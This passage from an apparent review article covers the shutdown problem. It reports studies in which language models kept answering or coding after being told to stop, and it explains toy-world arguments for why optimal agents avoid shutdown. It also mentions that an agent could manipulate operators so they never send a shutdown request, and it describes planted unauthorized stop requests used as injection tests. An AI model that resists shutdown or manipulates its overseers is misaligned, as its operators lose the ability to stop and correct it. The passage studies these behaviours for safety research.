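The same paper questions an earlier theorem by Thornley that helps motivate POST. Under that theorem's assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent a press. The paper draws an analogy to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog's preferences depend on whether somebody has asked, and an agent's could too. This is a good reason not to expect every agent to ignore requests. But a dog that drops things on command may still prefer to stay out of earshot, so obedience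 alone doesn't remove the incentive to prevent a request.

### What language models do when told to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced these rates to 2 percent for o3, 0 percent for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 percent.

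Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated their resistance to shutdown. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them also eliminated it, although an agent that valued its own survival would not want to be replaced. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes that the findings are weak evidence that models resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. It adds that completing the task could not have caused serious harm, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

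Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted six different shutdown requests at ten points in each of 150 recorded coding sessions and classified the replies of seven models, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorized operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repair tasks), 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4 percent on conversations with real developers.

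Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature system. In another set, they hid unauthorized requests in files or query results that the models read during a task, where stopping was the wrong response. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Fails to stop, with signature check | Fails to stop, without it | Obeys a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
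| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A low failure rate can therefore mean that a model stops for anyone. Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure, because some models carried on after confirming the signature, which accounted for 61 percent of the failures on the developer conversations.

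### Comparing the models with the toy worlds

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a toy world from 2021 work by Turner and colleagues. In this world, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them no further options. Turner's team inferred that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

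Most of the models in *ShutdownMod* stopped nearly every time, but this doesn't refute the prediction, which concerns optimal agents with a wide range of goals, whereas developers train language models to follow instructions. The tests also begin when the shutdown request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant. The two-step machine's jamming and the car factory's lobbying both happen before anyone presses the button, so *ShutdownMod* doesn't test either of them.

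Some results do fit the toy worlds. Schlatter's models resisted when shutdown would have interrupted an unfinished task. In *ShutdownMod*, with the signature check available, compliance was highest when the request explained that the task had been canceled and that nobody would use the work. In that case, an agent that cares only about the task gains nothing by continuing. Without the signature check, however, compliance was highest when the request came from a human overseer, so the wording or apparent authority of a request may matter as much as what the agent would lose.

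The timing of failures is harder to match. If finishing a task is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, finishing is worth 3.5 to an agent with ten steps left and 9 to an agent with one step left, so resistance should increase toward the end. On SWE-bench it rose from 0.3 to 1.2 percent, but on Terminal-Bench it peaked near the middle, and on the developer conversations it stayed about the same. In a toy world that rewards the agent for every step, like the car factory, resistance should decrease instead, because less reward remains near the end. Without knowing what a model's training rewarded, one can find a toy world to fit either an increase or a decrease.

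Other causes can produce the same behavior:

- **Unclear instructions.** A model may think that finishing the task takes priority. This fits the sharp drop in resistance when researchers clarified the request.
- **Doubt about the sender.** Fable 5's failures on Terminal-Bench fell from 23 percent to zero with the signature system, although the model had just as much work to lose. The system also added explicit options and a reminder, so the signature may not deserve all the credit.
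- **Habit.** A model may simply continue the pattern of the conversation. On SWE-bench, 52 percent of the failures came with no stated reason.
- **Awareness of the test.** A model may comply because it recognizes an evaluation. Outside judges, themselves language models, found the developer conversations much harder to recognize as tests than the benchmark tasks.

The models' own explanations don't show which cause is at work. Another model sorted those explanations into categories, and Biyani and colleagues caution that the labels don't establish motives. A better test would change one possible cause at a time, for example by varying how much completed work the model would lose while keeping the request and its signature the same.

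### Choosing a simulation, a proof or an experiment

The right method depends on the claim. The claim that a reward function never gives an agent a reason to touch its off switch is about the best action, so the right method is to search for counterexamples with an exact planner, then try to prove the claim if none turn up.

Testing a claim that training with some reward function produces a safe agent requires trained networks. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is perfectly neutral, but it took Cullen and colleagues' experiment to show that networks reach about 0.75 on new grids. When such an experiment gives poor results, running an exact planner in the same world helps locate the fault. If the planner also behaves badly, the reward function is wrong, and if only the network does, the training is more likely the problem. For the two-tile world, this check would take very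 little computation and would show whether the bad behavior comes from the large bonus's incentives or from the network's failure to learn them.

A claim about how an existing model behaves has to be tested on that model, in several settings. Qwen's failure rate was 0.9 percent on SWE-bench and 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, and analyzing a toy world could not have produced either number.

Claims about future systems are the hardest to check, because nobody can test those systems yet. An experiment can show whether resistance grows from one generation of models to the next, but a low rate of resistance today may only mean that current models miss opportunities that a better planner would use. A simulation can include such a planner, though someone still has to argue that future training will produce anything like it.
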